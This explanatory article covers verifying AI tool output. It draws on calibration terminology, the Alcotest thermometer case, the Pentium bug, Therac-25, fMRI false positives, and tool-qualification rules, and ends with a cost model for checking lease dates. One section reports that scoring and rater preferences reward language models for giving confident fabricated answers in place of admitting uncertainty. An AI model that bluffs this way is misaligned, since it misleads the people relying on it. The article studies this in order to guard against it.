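# Checking the output of AI tools: automated checks and the user's duty to verify

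## What calibration, verification and validation mean

Verification of AI output means checking what an AI tool has produced before anyone relies on it. For example, a lawyer looks up each court case that a chatbot cited in her brief, or a property manager compares the dates a program extracted with the leases themselves. Somebody also has to test the tool to learn how often it goes wrong. Long before AI tools, laboratories compared their instruments with known references, and software engineers tested their programs against written requirements. People who check AI tools have borrowed terms from both fields, sometimes loosely, so it helps to start with what the terms mean in those fields.

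### The terms in measurement and in software

The standard dictionary of metrology, the science of measurement, is OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), which specialists call the VIM. A joint committee of eight international organisations is responsible for it. The next edition, ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, was still a draft in 2026.

The VIM's definition of calibration, reproduced in the Collège Français de Métrologie's *What is a calibration?*, has two steps. The first establishes, under specified conditions, how an instrument's readings relate to the values of measurement standards, with the uncertainty of both. The second uses that relation to turn later readings into measurement results. Suppose a kitchen scale shows 1.02 kg with a certified one-kilogram weight on it. Writing down that the scale reads 20 grams high at one kilogram, give or take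 a gram, is a calibration, and the cook can subtract 20 grams from then on. The scale has not changed. Turning a screw until the display shows 1.00 is a different operation, called adjustment, although the button for it often says "calibrate". After an adjustment, someone has to compare the scale with the weight again to find out how well it worked.

Verification means checking that an item meets a stated requirement. A scale that must be accurate to within 5 grams fails verification if its error is larger than that. Validation means checking that an item that meets its requirements is also fit for its intended use. A tolerance of 5 grams is good enough for weighing flour but not medicines. Software engineers use the two words in much the same way. A payroll program passes verification if it computes tax as its specification requires, but it still fails validation if the specification describes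 last year's tax rules. Testing the program against that specification will not reveal the fault.

### A breath tester and a missing thermometer

New Jersey's police began using the Alcotest 7110 in 2000. It is a Draeger machine that estimates a driver's blood alcohol from a breath sample, and its reading is often the only evidence for a conviction. In 2008 the Supreme Court of New Jersey accepted Alcotest readings as proof, on condition that the State recalibrate each machine every six months. The court's decision in *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018) depended on a single step in that recalibration. Most of the technical detail comes from Joseph Lisa, a retired judge whom the court appointed as special master to hear the experts.

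The reference standard is a bottle of water and alcohol of known strength. A police coordinator pours it into a glass jar and heats it to 34 °C, the accepted temperature of human breath. Some of the alcohol evaporates into the air above the liquid, where its concentration at 34 °C is known, so the vapour can substitute for a breath sample. The coordinator prepares four jars, with strengths of 0.04, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.16 per cent. After an hour he checks each one with a hand-held digital thermometer, and he may continue only if every jar is within 0.2 degrees of 34 °C.

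He then connects the 0.10 jar and runs the CALIBRATE function. In the VIM's terms, this is an adjustment. The instrument resets itself to report the jar's vapour as 0.10, whatever its true strength. For verification, the machine then measures the same jar three times, which gives some evidence of repeatability, meaning how closely readings agree when someone measures the same thing in the same way within a short time. It measures each of the other three jars twice to show that it also reads correctly at strengths other than the one used to set it. Finally, it measures a fresh bottle of 0.10 solution from a different batch.

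This depends on the temperature. Warmer liquid gives off more alcohol, about 7 per cent more per degree, according to Thomas Brettell, the state chemist who wrote the procedure, and Andreas Stolz, the expert for the defence. A jar at 33 °C therefore produces vapour of about 0.093, which the instrument then reports as 0.10, so every later reading is about 7 per cent too high. A driver whose true level is 0.075 gets a reading of 0.080, which is the legal limit. (The Supreme Court of New Jersey printed 0.082, but 7 per cent of 0.075 is only 0.005.) A jar at 35 °C makes later readings too low.

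In 2016 the State charged one coordinator, a police sergeant, with failing to use the thermometer on three machines and certifying that he had. He had calibrated machines in five counties over seven years, and 20,667 people had given breath samples on them. Coordinators did not write down the thermometer readings, so nobody could show whether he had taken the step on his other machines. Eileen Cassidy had pleaded guilty based on a reading from one of those machines.

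### Why the machine's own safeguards did not suffice

The State argued that the separate thermometer was unnecessary because two Draeger temperature probes plug into the Alcotest during the procedure. The Supreme Court of New Jersey rejected this, in part because the probes' readings lacked traceability. A measurement result is traceable when a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to an accepted standard, with the uncertainty known at each link. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps the standards. Draeger checked its probes once a year in a water bath, whose temperature it measured with thermometers it described as traceable. But checking a probe against a traceable thermometer does not by itself make the probe's readings traceable, and Draeger had never worked out the uncertainty of those readings.

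Brian Shaffer, a Draeger specialist, made the best case for the fail-safes. He testified that a bad calibration would slip through only if ten separate heaters, probes and solutions all failed together by matching amounts, which he called "pretty unimaginable". Lisa saw the appeal of the argument and accepted that the solutions were accurate, but found that three small faults would be enough. The heater in the police station's own jar could run slightly off, and both probes could misread by about the same amount. Each probe has a correction number that the coordinator types into the machine, and no record shows what he typed. One wrong digit shifts the temperature reading. The right number can also change during the year between Draeger's checks because of drift, a slow change in the probe's behaviour.

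Such faults could pass under the tolerances in evidence. If the station's jar is at 33.6 °C and both probes read 0.2 degrees too high, the jar shows as 33.8 and passes. The coordinator's other jars, which are at 34.0, show as 34.2 and pass too. The instrument now reads about 2.8 per cent high, so it reports a true 0.078 as 0.080. It still passes the later tests, which allow an error of 5 per cent or 0.005, whichever is greater. A check with the hand-held thermometer would have stopped the procedure at the first jar.

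Agreement between several devices is weak evidence when they all depend on the same source. Draeger made and certified the machine, the heaters and the probes. If its workshop had once mistaken 33 °C for 34 °C, all the devices would have agreed and been wrong. Brettell testified that he had added an independent thermometer to the procedure for this reason. Lisa thought an error of that size was very unlikely to go unnoticed, but mainly because the other coordinators were using their own thermometers every day.

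### Known and unknown uncertainty

Stolz explained to the special master that a measurement result is always a range within which the true value lies, and that scientists have no difficulty with this as long as they know how wide the range is. Suppose a breath tester reads 0.083 and the legal limit is 0.080. If the uncertainty is 0.002 either way, the driver is over the limit. If it is 0.005, the reading does not settle the matter, and a court can take that into account. If the uncertainty is unknown, the court cannot tell which of these cases applies, and it cannot allow a safety margin because nobody knows how large the margin should be. Brettell, although a witness for the State, agreed that leaving out the thermometer reduced certainty by an amount no one could quantify.

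The Supreme Court of New Jersey decided the case on the burden of proof, without finding that the 20,667 readings were wrong. The State had to show that a machine calibrated without the thermometer was reliable, and it could not say how much skipping that step had reduced reliability. Lisa had described the likelihood of an undetected bad calibration as "not great", though plausible enough that some would occur among the roughly 1,200 calibrations the State carried out each year. The readings could convict people on their own, and the thermometer check took about half a minute per jar. Both facts support the ruling, though one can think it hard on the prosecution because the machines may well have been accurate.

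The court made the affected results inadmissible. It ordered the State to notify every affected defendant, relaxed the five-year limit on reopening convictions and let stayed cases go forward. It also vacated Cassidy's conviction, although she had since died, and urged the State to have coordinators record the thermometer readings in future. In January the Supreme Court of New Jersey (2019) noted that more than 13,000 of the cases had ended in findings of guilt, and put one judge in charge of them statewide, with power to dismiss.

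Years later, a second special inquiry, described in the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State v. Thomas Zingis* (2024), found that the State still had not identified everyone who gave a sample on the sergeant's machines or notified all the defendants whom the ruling affected. The court therefore required prosecutors who seek a heavier sentence because of an earlier drunk-driving conviction to disclose whether that conviction involved one of his machines, if the earlier arrest fell between November 2008 and April 2016. Thomas Zingis's own earlier reading did not come from one of these machines. Establishing this took a search through a spreadsheet of 236,664 breath tests and a comparison with the list of machines that the sergeant had calibrated.

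### Why software needs verification though it does not wear out

One good test of a program may not be enough, even though programs don't age as temperature probes do. Given the same input and settings, an ordinary program will do in ten years what it does today.

The Alcotest's internal software was the same version in 2018 as at the time of the 2008 ruling, but a coordinator who typed the wrong correction number would still have got wrong temperatures from it. Lisa gave no weight to the argument that other states managed without the thermometer, partly because Draeger customised the software for each state. A procedure that works for Alabama's configuration may not work for New Jersey's.

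A verification result for office software also holds only for the version and settings tested, and for inputs like those in the test. A program that reads dates correctly from typed documents may fail on scanned ones. The date 04/05/2026 means 4 May under one regional setting and 5 April under another. An update may change either behaviour, even if no one in the office changes anything. Some defects are present from the first day but appear only when a particular input triggers them.

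### From instruments to AI tools

Most AI tools that people now use for office work use a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. It writes an answer by making that prediction over and over. Developers train the model further to be helpful, and many tools also let it search the web or read the user's files.

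The best-known fault of AI models is hallucination, in which they invent content and present it as fact. It results from how they compose text. A model can produce a court citation in the usual form, with two names, a court and a year, whether or not the case exists, and the sentence reads equally well either way. Letting the tool search and read files reduces the problem but does not remove it. Many tools also choose partly at random among likely continuations, so the same question can get different answers. The user therefore has to test an AI tool for the repeatability expected of ordinary software.

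A firm might use an AI tool to read one date from each of 1,000 leases a month. A reference set, a collection of leases whose correct dates the firm already knows, serves as the reference standard. Someone runs the tool on this set and counts the wrong answers. The share of wrong answers gives the tool's error rate, with an uncertainty that shrinks as the set grows. For traceability, the known dates should go back to people who read the signed leases. If the dates came from another AI tool, or from an earlier run of the same one, the firm has the same problem as a laboratory that checks Draeger's heaters with Draeger's probes.

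An AI tool's errors may be impossible to correct in the way an instrument's can be. The Alcotest's temperature error is smooth and predictable, at 7 per cent per degree, so anyone who knew the temperature could correct the reading. An AI tool may read 99 leases perfectly and give a date that is ten years out on the hundredth. Testing such a tool on a reference set is therefore closer to verification than to calibration in the VIM's sense. The test can show whether the tool meets a requirement, such as no more than one wrong date in a hundred, but it cannot supply a correction for the next lease.

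For the same reason, checking a tool and checking an output are separate jobs. If the error rate is 2 per cent, the firm should expect about 20 wrong dates a month, but it won't know which leases have them. Comparing one date with its lease shows whether that date is right, but provides almost no information about the other 999. A firm can skip checking individual outputs only where prior testing has shown the tool to be reliable enough for that particular task, which engineers call tool qualification. Validation is a separate question, because the tool might return every lease's expiry date correctly when the firm needs the last day on which it can give notice.

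In the earlier Alcotest litigation, Samuel Chappell, who had worked at NIST for 38 years, described three stages of control over an instrument that produces legal evidence. Officials first approve the type of instrument, then verify the individual instrument before use, then verify it again at intervals. In *Cassidy*, the State pointed out that the heated jars were on a federal list of approved products, and Lisa relied on Chappell's testimony in response. He reasoned that approval showed the manufacturer could make a good jar, but not whether a given jar was heating properly years later. A provider's published test scores for an AI tool are likewise evidence about the product in general. The user still has to test the tool on the firm's own leases, and test it again after an update.

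### Three things people call calibration

In writing about AI, "calibration" often means how closely a tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right, rather than the calibration of an instrument. Confidence calibration is a clearer name for this. Suppose the lease tool marks 200 dates as "90 per cent certain". If about 180 of them are correct, its confidence is well calibrated at that level, and if only 150 are, the tool is overconfident. A well-calibrated tool can still be inaccurate. One that reports 60 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated but wrong on two leases in five. Good confidence calibration helps the user decide where to look first.

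The word is also applied to users, who are advised to have "calibrated trust", meaning trust in proportion to how reliable the tool is. A user with calibrated trust can still make many mistakes. For example, a clerk who knows that the tool is right 90 per cent of the time might accept 90 per cent of its dates, picked at random. The clerk's overall trust matches the tool's reliability, but out of 100 dates the clerk will on average accept 9 that are wrong and reject 9 that are right. Appropriate reliance is a more demanding aim, which means accepting an output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To do that, the clerk needs evidence about the particular date, and usually the quickest way to get it is to open the lease.

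## How unexpected flaws get into new tools

Manufacturers usually test new tools before selling them, but some flaws still reach users. In a few cases, engineers and scientists have identified both the original mistake and the reason nobody noticed it. The best-documented cases are older than today's AI tools, which can fail in the same ways and in some ways specific to AI.

### The Pentium division bug

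Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, divided numbers faster than earlier chips because it worked out two binary digits of the answer at a time instead of one. At each step it used the leading digits of the divisor and of the remainder so far to look up the next part of the answer in a table built into the chip. Many of the table's 2,048 cells stood for combinations that cannot occur in a division, and Intel's engineers filled those with zeros.

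They drew the edge of this unused region in the wrong place. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a microscope study of the chip, identified 16 cells that held a 0 and should have held a 2, five of which divisions could reach. The method tolerates small misjudgements, because a later step can subtract what an earlier one overshot, but it cannot recover from a 0 in place of a 2. Intel blamed a script that had left out some entries when copying the table. The microscope study disputes this, since the 16 cells lie exactly where a mathematical mistake would put them. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, had raised that possibility at the time.

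On the flawed Pentium, only about one in 9 billion random divisions goes wrong, and the error is usually in the ninth or tenth decimal digit. *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) proves that an error can occur only if the divisor has six consecutive ones at a particular place in its binary form. Testing missed the fault only partly because errors were rare. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 1995) points out that a careful tester tries to exercise every part of a design, but will not write a test for a table cell that he believes no calculation can reach. Testing with random numbers works better because it does not depend on what the tester believes. By Pratt's figures, a Pentium that did nothing but divide random numbers would make an error about every 75 minutes, but someone would have had to compare each answer with a correct one to notice it.

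Intel found the fault in its Pentium chip during its own testing in May 1994, considered it trivial, and corrected the design without announcing it. That October Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, noticed wrong results in his research on prime numbers. Three Pentium computers gave the wrong answer for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441, while his older computers gave the right one. Repeating the calculation on the same machine would not have revealed the error, because a Pentium with the fault makes the same mistake every time.

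Intel estimated that a typical user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold a competing processor, estimated that some customers would meet one every few days. The rate depends heavily on which numbers people divide. Pratt took whole numbers below 100, subtracted a millionth from each (so that 5 became 4.999999) and divided them by one another. About one division in 400 then had an error of at least one part in a million. An error rate measured on one kind of input may therefore be millions of times too low for another. Intel's estimate was probably closer for ordinary users, since Nicely seems to be the only person who came across the bug in real work. Intel replaced the chips anyway, at a cost of $475 million.

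### The Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987. It could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did. The beam struck a metal target, producing X-rays that then passed through a thick filter, which spread them out and weakened them. A turntable moved the target and filter into place. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in another position, it hit the patient at close to full strength.

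On the older Therac-20, mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits guarded against this. AECL chose not to duplicate all of them on the new machine and used software for much of the protection, some of it reused from earlier models. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, the company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use.

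*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return until she reached the bottom of the screen, which displayed "verified" and "beam ready". One part of the program had already read the first entry and was setting the magnets for it, which took about eight seconds. It did not read the entry again. Another part moved the turntable according to the corrected entry. This left the magnets set for X-rays and the turntable set for electrons, and the software had no check for the mismatch.

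The patient, who should have received 180 rads, probably received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. The intense beam overwhelmed the machine's sensors, so the display showed far too small a dose. The operator pressed the key to continue because she was used to harmless pauses, and the machine fired again. The man died five months later.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, checked the machine's calibration and found nothing wrong. Two AECL engineers tested it for a day and could not reproduce the fault. The centre put the machine back into use on 7 April, and four days later it gave a second patient a fatal overdose. Hager and the operator then repeated her keystrokes until they could trigger the error at will. The fault appeared only when someone edited the entry quickly, so this took practice. An operator became more likely to cause it as she gained experience, and engineers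 who typed slowly could have tested the machine for weeks without seeing it.

The Therac-20 had the same error in its software. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that the machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, he traced the blown fuses to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. The protective circuits had kept the beam off, so a potentially lethal error had looked like a minor electrical problem. The Therac-20's good safety record was evidence that the software was safe with those circuits, but not that it would be safe without them.

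The Therac-25's record could not have revealed its flaws either. Its software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and the Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients. Leveson argues that nobody can make operators responsible for verification without giving them a way to detect errors, and at Tyler the only dose reading was the false one on the screen. AECL eventually added a hardware circuit that, according to Leveson and Turner, shuts off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too high. The circuit works whatever the cause of the overdose, so its designers did not have to know about every fault in the program.

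### False positives in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows which parts of the brain are active during a task. The software divides the brain into small cubes and tests each one for activity. With so many cubes, chance alone will make some of them look active. Researchers therefore often count only clusters of neighbouring active cubes that are too large to be likely by chance. They normally set the software so that an analysis with nothing to find has a 5 per cent chance of reporting a cluster.

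To calculate how large a chance cluster can be, the common programs assumed that the similarity between cubes falls off with distance along a particular bell-shaped curve. In real scans it falls off more slowly, so large clusters turn up by chance more often than the programs predict.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested three widely used programs on brain scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They ran 3 million analyses, either comparing randomly chosen groups of these people or treating the scans as if the people had been performing a task. There was no real effect, so any cluster the software reported was a false positive. In the worst cases, 70 per cent of the analyses produced at least one false cluster. The Register (2016) compared the finding to a bonfire of thousands of scientific papers.

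The methods had been in use for many years. In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), an earlier version of the work, Eklund and colleagues explained that researchers had mostly validated them on simulated scans because real ones were expensive. The noise from a living person in a scanner is very hard to simulate, and a simulation whose noise follows the assumed curve cannot show that the curve is wrong. The test on real scans became practical once laboratories began to share their data. For comparison, Eklund and colleagues used a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often large clusters appear. It does not need the assumed curve, and its false positive rate stayed near 5 per cent when comparing two groups, but not always when analysing a single group.

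Researchers dispute how much of the literature was affected. The paper first said that its results called some 40,000 studies into question, and the journal later published a correction. The worst results came from a loose setting for deciding which cubes may join a cluster, and a stricter setting performed much better. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, estimated that at least 10 per cent of 23,000 published studies had used the loose setting. The maintainers of one of the programs replied in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017) that typical error rates were much lower than the highlighted ones and called the paper's conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist". Another reply, *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, argued that specialists already knew the method failed at loose settings. That may be true, but many users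 were evidently unaware of it. Of 270 cluster studies in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, 121 used a looser setting than the recommended one and 21 did not report theirs. One of the programs used the loose setting by default.

### The limits of testing for rare faults

More testing would have helped in all of these cases, but no practical amount can rule out a rare fault. If a fault affects a share p of inputs, the chance that a random test of n inputs misses it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the lease tool misreads one lease in 10,000 because of an unusual layout. A test on 300 leases has a 97 per cent chance of missing the fault. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, the firm would need to test about 30,000 leases, which is two and a half years of its work.

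Testing takes impractically long when software must be reliable enough for machines that can kill people. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a program that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

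Fixing faults as they appear does not solve this problem, because the common ones appear first and each remaining one takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers removed faults from a program one by one. The program failed on about 11 per cent of inputs after the second repair and 0.26 per cent after the third. Three further repairs reduced the rate only to 0.08 per cent. Extending the trend, they calculated that the last fault that had to be removed to reach the one-in-a-billion target would take about 340,000 years to appear. Any change to the program can also introduce new faults.

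Most office work has much lower requirements. If the tool misreads one lease in 50, a test on 300 randomly chosen leases will almost certainly reveal the problem. A firm can therefore test whether errors are common, provided that the test leases resemble the ones the tool will process. The firm still needs a way to catch rare errors, or to limit the damage, when they occur.

### Why language models guess

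AI tools based on language models have a further problem that begins in training, because the models learn from text in which many facts follow no pattern. A model can learn the usual form of a lease date from thousands of examples, but it cannot use them to work out the date in a lease it has not read. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that when a model cannot distinguish true statements from false ones, ordinary statistical pressure leads it to produce some false ones.

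Scoring then makes the problem worse by rewarding guesses. Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 per cent chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and the model would do better to abstain. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the leading tests in this direction, and think that adding separate tests for hallucination will not be enough.

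Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how raters tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hesitant ones. The model can then score better with a plausible made-up answer than with "I don't know".

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Because the proof concerns all possible inputs, it does not set a minimum error rate for a particular task, such as reading leases. The review also cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well how likely their answers are to be right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A tool may therefore be able to flag some of its own guesses, but users cannot assume that it will.

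### Uneven skill and inconsistent answers

An AI tool that can do a hard task may still fail at an easier one of the same kind, which people would not expect of a person. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) proposes finding the hardest level of a task at which a model makes no mistakes, using mathematics problems that range from a single sum to high school questions. For someone who depends on a tool, this level is more useful to know than the hardest problem the tool has solved.

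Google researchers took up the same question in November 2026 with a test of 544 questions that people find easy. In one example from Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign in a picture. The test measures whether a model answers such questions, and slight variations of them, correctly every time rather than just once. At the launch, Google reported that leading models had improved significantly on the test over the previous six months.

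Being right every time is much harder than being right once. If a tool is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are random, it will get three tries in a row right only 91 per cent of the time. If its errors also depend on the wording, a correct answer to one version of a question is weak evidence that the tool will answer a reworded version correctly.

### Fluent text and invented speech

When a person writes about something they don't understand, the sentences often become vague or the details don't fit together. Supervisors rely on such signs to decide what to read closely. A language model writes a guess in the same clear and confident prose as a correct answer, so the reader loses this warning.

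Transcription tools can have the same fault, although their only task is to write down what someone said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested the 2023 version of OpenAI's speech recognition program Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these invented passages, 38 per cent were harmful, for example because they added violence to what the speaker had said. They were more common in recordings with longer pauses.

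When an older dictation program misheard a word, it often produced nonsense that a reader could spot. A sentence invented by a newer program usually fits the text around it. In a doctor's notes, it might describe a symptom that the patient never mentioned, and someone who reads only the notes has no reason to doubt it.

### What a check must look for

The Pentium case is a reason to draw test cases at random from real work, including odd documents that everyone assumes the tool will handle or will never receive. The correct answers should come from a source other than the tool, as Nicely's came from his older computers. Running the tool twice and comparing the results will reveal inconsistent answers, but not an error that it makes every time.

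Before replacing a process, a firm should find out which problems it catches, including those nobody designed it to catch. A clerk who types in dates by hand will notice that page 12 of a lease is missing. If an AI tool takes over the typing, the firm needs another way to check for missing pages. The firm should also find out why minor stoppages happen, since the fault that blew fuses in Chicago was the one that killed patients in Texas.

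Eklund and colleagues' method also works for AI tools. They gave the software data in which there was nothing to find and counted how often it found something. A firm can give its tool leases with no break date (the date on which a tenant may end the lease early) and count how often the tool supplies one. This tests directly for guessing, which would never show up in a set of leases that all contain the date.

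An AI tool's skill is uneven, so the test has to use the firm's own task and kinds of document, with some repeats and small variations. Good prose isn't evidence of accuracy, so whoever checks an output has to compare it with the lease or the recording. A clinic can't do this if it deletes its recordings once it has the transcripts.

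## Deciding which outputs to check and how hard

A firm that uses an AI tool can check every output, or test the tool thoroughly beforehand and then check only some outputs. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices faced the same choice with ordinary software long ago, and each industry has rules for it.

### The rule for aircraft software

Companies that write software for aircraft usually follow a standard called DO-178C, which lists the steps they must take to verify that software. A companion standard, DO-330, covers the tools they use. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts both as one way, though not the only way, of meeting its regulations in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

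According to *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), by a user group called the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that the standard requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. For example, a program that turns engineers' diagrams into source code needs no qualification if an engineer compares the code with the diagrams afterwards. If nobody does, and the code belongs to the most safety-critical class of software, the company has to show that the program meets 76 objectives. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, usually needs no qualification because later tests of the software also test the compiler's output.

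A tool that only looks for errors can miss one, but it cannot introduce one into the aircraft. Most tools of this sort have to meet only 14 objectives, and the company needs no evidence of how the supplier built them. The company can avoid these requirements too if it confirms the tool's results independently. But confirming that the tool missed nothing requires repeating the search, in which case the tool has saved very little work.

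Under DO-178C, a qualified tool must provide at least as much confidence as the process it replaces, according to LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*. By the same standard, a firm whose clerks used to get one lease date in 100 wrong could reasonably accept a tool that does no worse, as long as its mistakes are no more expensive than the clerks'. The firm would need to know how often the clerks were wrong, and few firms have measured that.

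If a qualified tool or its surroundings change, the FAA expects the company to analyse the effect. This suits tools that change rarely and give the same output every time. In *AI-Based Tooling*, a workshop talk on safety-critical software, Charrier (2026) pointed out that AI results are probabilistic and so fit the process badly, and concluded that a human has to stay in the loop until someone updates the standard. For aircraft, people therefore have to check what the AI tool produces. An office can decide for itself whether people check the output of its date-reading tool, because no regulator requires the tool to be deterministic and the office can measure how often it is wrong.

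### Cars and medical devices

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, which has them rate each tool in two ways. As Siemens explains, tool impact is about whether the tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one. Tool error detection is about how confident the company is that someone or something will prevent or catch the tool's malfunctions. The two ratings together give a tool confidence level:

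| | High confidence of catching a malfunction | Medium confidence | All other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool cannot introduce or miss an error | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| Tool could introduce or miss an error | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |

Level 1 is the best, and only levels 2 and 3 require qualification. A carmaker can therefore avoid qualifying a risky tool by adding a good check after it, as long as the check happens every time. *Generation and Verification* (2026), which describes an AI coding assistant for car software, argues that developers must be able to run the verification themselves, because a check that the AI can skip is not reliable.

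The US Food and Drug Administration's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) covers software that manufacturers use to make medical devices, including AI tools, but not the software inside the devices. The agency issued this guidance in February 2026, replacing a version from September 2025. The law requires manufacturers to validate the software they use, but the guidance on how to do so is not binding. The guidance recommends the most rigorous testing where a failure could foreseeably make a device unsafe, which it calls a high process risk.

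In one of the FDA's examples, a program orders materials and delivers them to the production line, where a qualified person checks them before use. A mix-up would be a nuisance, but the person should reject the wrong materials, so the process risk is not high. In a second example, the program has the same ordering feature but also does the checking, which makes the risk high. Similarly, a spreadsheet may need no extra testing if staff only record oven temperatures in it, but a formula that uses those temperatures to judge the process might need it.

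In all three industries a company has less to prove about a tool if someone checks its output later. That is sensible if the later check is good enough. In its first example, the FDA assumes that the qualified person will notice the wrong materials. If people notice only half of such mix-ups, the risk may be high after all.

### What it costs to check 1,000 leases

The industry rules rely on judgements about how bad a failure would be and how likely someone is to notice it. For routine office work, a firm can often put rough numbers on both, and on how often the tool fails.

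Suppose the firm's lease tool produces 1,000 dates a month, and the firm has found by testing that 2 per cent of them are wrong. A clerk can check a date against the lease for £3 and catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones. Each wrong date left uncorrected costs the firm £500 on average.

Without any checking, the firm can expect 20 wrong dates a month and a loss of £10,000. Having the clerk check all 1,000 leases costs £3,000. The clerk catches 16 of the 20 errors, and the other four cost £2,000, so the total is £5,000. Checking saves the firm £5,000 a month.

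To find the point at which checking stops paying, let p be the error rate, d the detection rate, c the cost of one check and L the loss from one uncaught error. Checking one lease costs c. The chance that its date is wrong and that the clerk notices is p × d, so the check saves p × d × L on average. Checking pays if p × d × L is greater than c, or in other words if

p > c / (d × L)

With the firm's figures this is 3 / (0.8 × 500), or 0.75 per cent. The tool's error rate is 2 per cent, so the firm should check. The break-even rate depends heavily on what an error costs and how good the check is:

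| Loss from an uncaught error | Break-even error rate if the check catches 80% | Break-even error rate if the check catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | 3.75% | 7.5% |
| £500 | 0.75% | 1.5% |
| £5,000 | 0.075% | 0.15% |

If an error costs £100, the firm should leave this tool's dates unchecked, since it would spend £3,000 to prevent £1,600 of losses. If an error costs £5,000, it should check even a tool that is wrong once in 1,000 leases. A weaker check raises the break-even error rate because each £3 spent prevents less loss. It doesn't make the tool any safer, so a firm with a weak check should first try to improve the check.

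The formula leaves out the cost of correcting the errors the clerk catches and the time the clerk loses to false alarms. If each correction costs £20, the break-even rate rises only slightly, to 0.78 per cent.

### Choosing which leases to check

An average error rate can hide large differences between documents. Suppose 800 of the leases are typed and the tool misreads 0.5 per cent of them, while the other 200 are poor scans and it misreads 8 per cent. That makes 4 errors in the typed leases and 16 in the scans, so the overall rate is still 2 per cent. The rate for typed leases is below break-even, and the rate for scans is far above it. If the clerk checks only the scans, the checking costs £600 and about 7 errors get through, costing another £3,600. The total is £4,200, compared with £5,000 for checking everything.

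The firm can also sort leases by value. At a 2 per cent error rate, a £3 check is worth doing if a wrong date on that lease would cost more than £187.50. A clerk could skip the lease on a parking space and check the one on a warehouse.

The same reasoning shows how hard to check. After the clerk has checked all 1,000 leases, 4 wrong dates remain, an error rate of 0.4 per cent. This is below the break-even rate of 0.75 per cent. Having a second clerk check every lease again would cost £3,000 and save at most about £1,600, probably less, since errors that one clerk missed tend to be hard to see. If each error cost £5,000, a second check could easily be worthwhile.

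In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out how many minutes a checker should spend on an output. Lijo assumes that the chance of finding an error, if there is one, is the same in every minute. The checker should stop when another minute of checking is expected to save less than a minute of later work. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes on average to find, 10 minutes to fix, and 10 hours to deal with if it gets through. The checker should then stop when the chance that an error remains has fallen to 0.85 per cent. That takes about 12 minutes if the tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time and about 4 minutes if it is wrong 2 per cent of the time.

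A better tool may therefore not lead to better work. Someone who checks in this way lets through errors at the same rate of 0.85 per cent with either tool, and the better tool only saves them time. Quality improves only when the tool becomes so accurate that checking is no longer worth the effort, or when checking becomes easier. The exact result assumes a steady search, and the rate changes somewhat with other search patterns.

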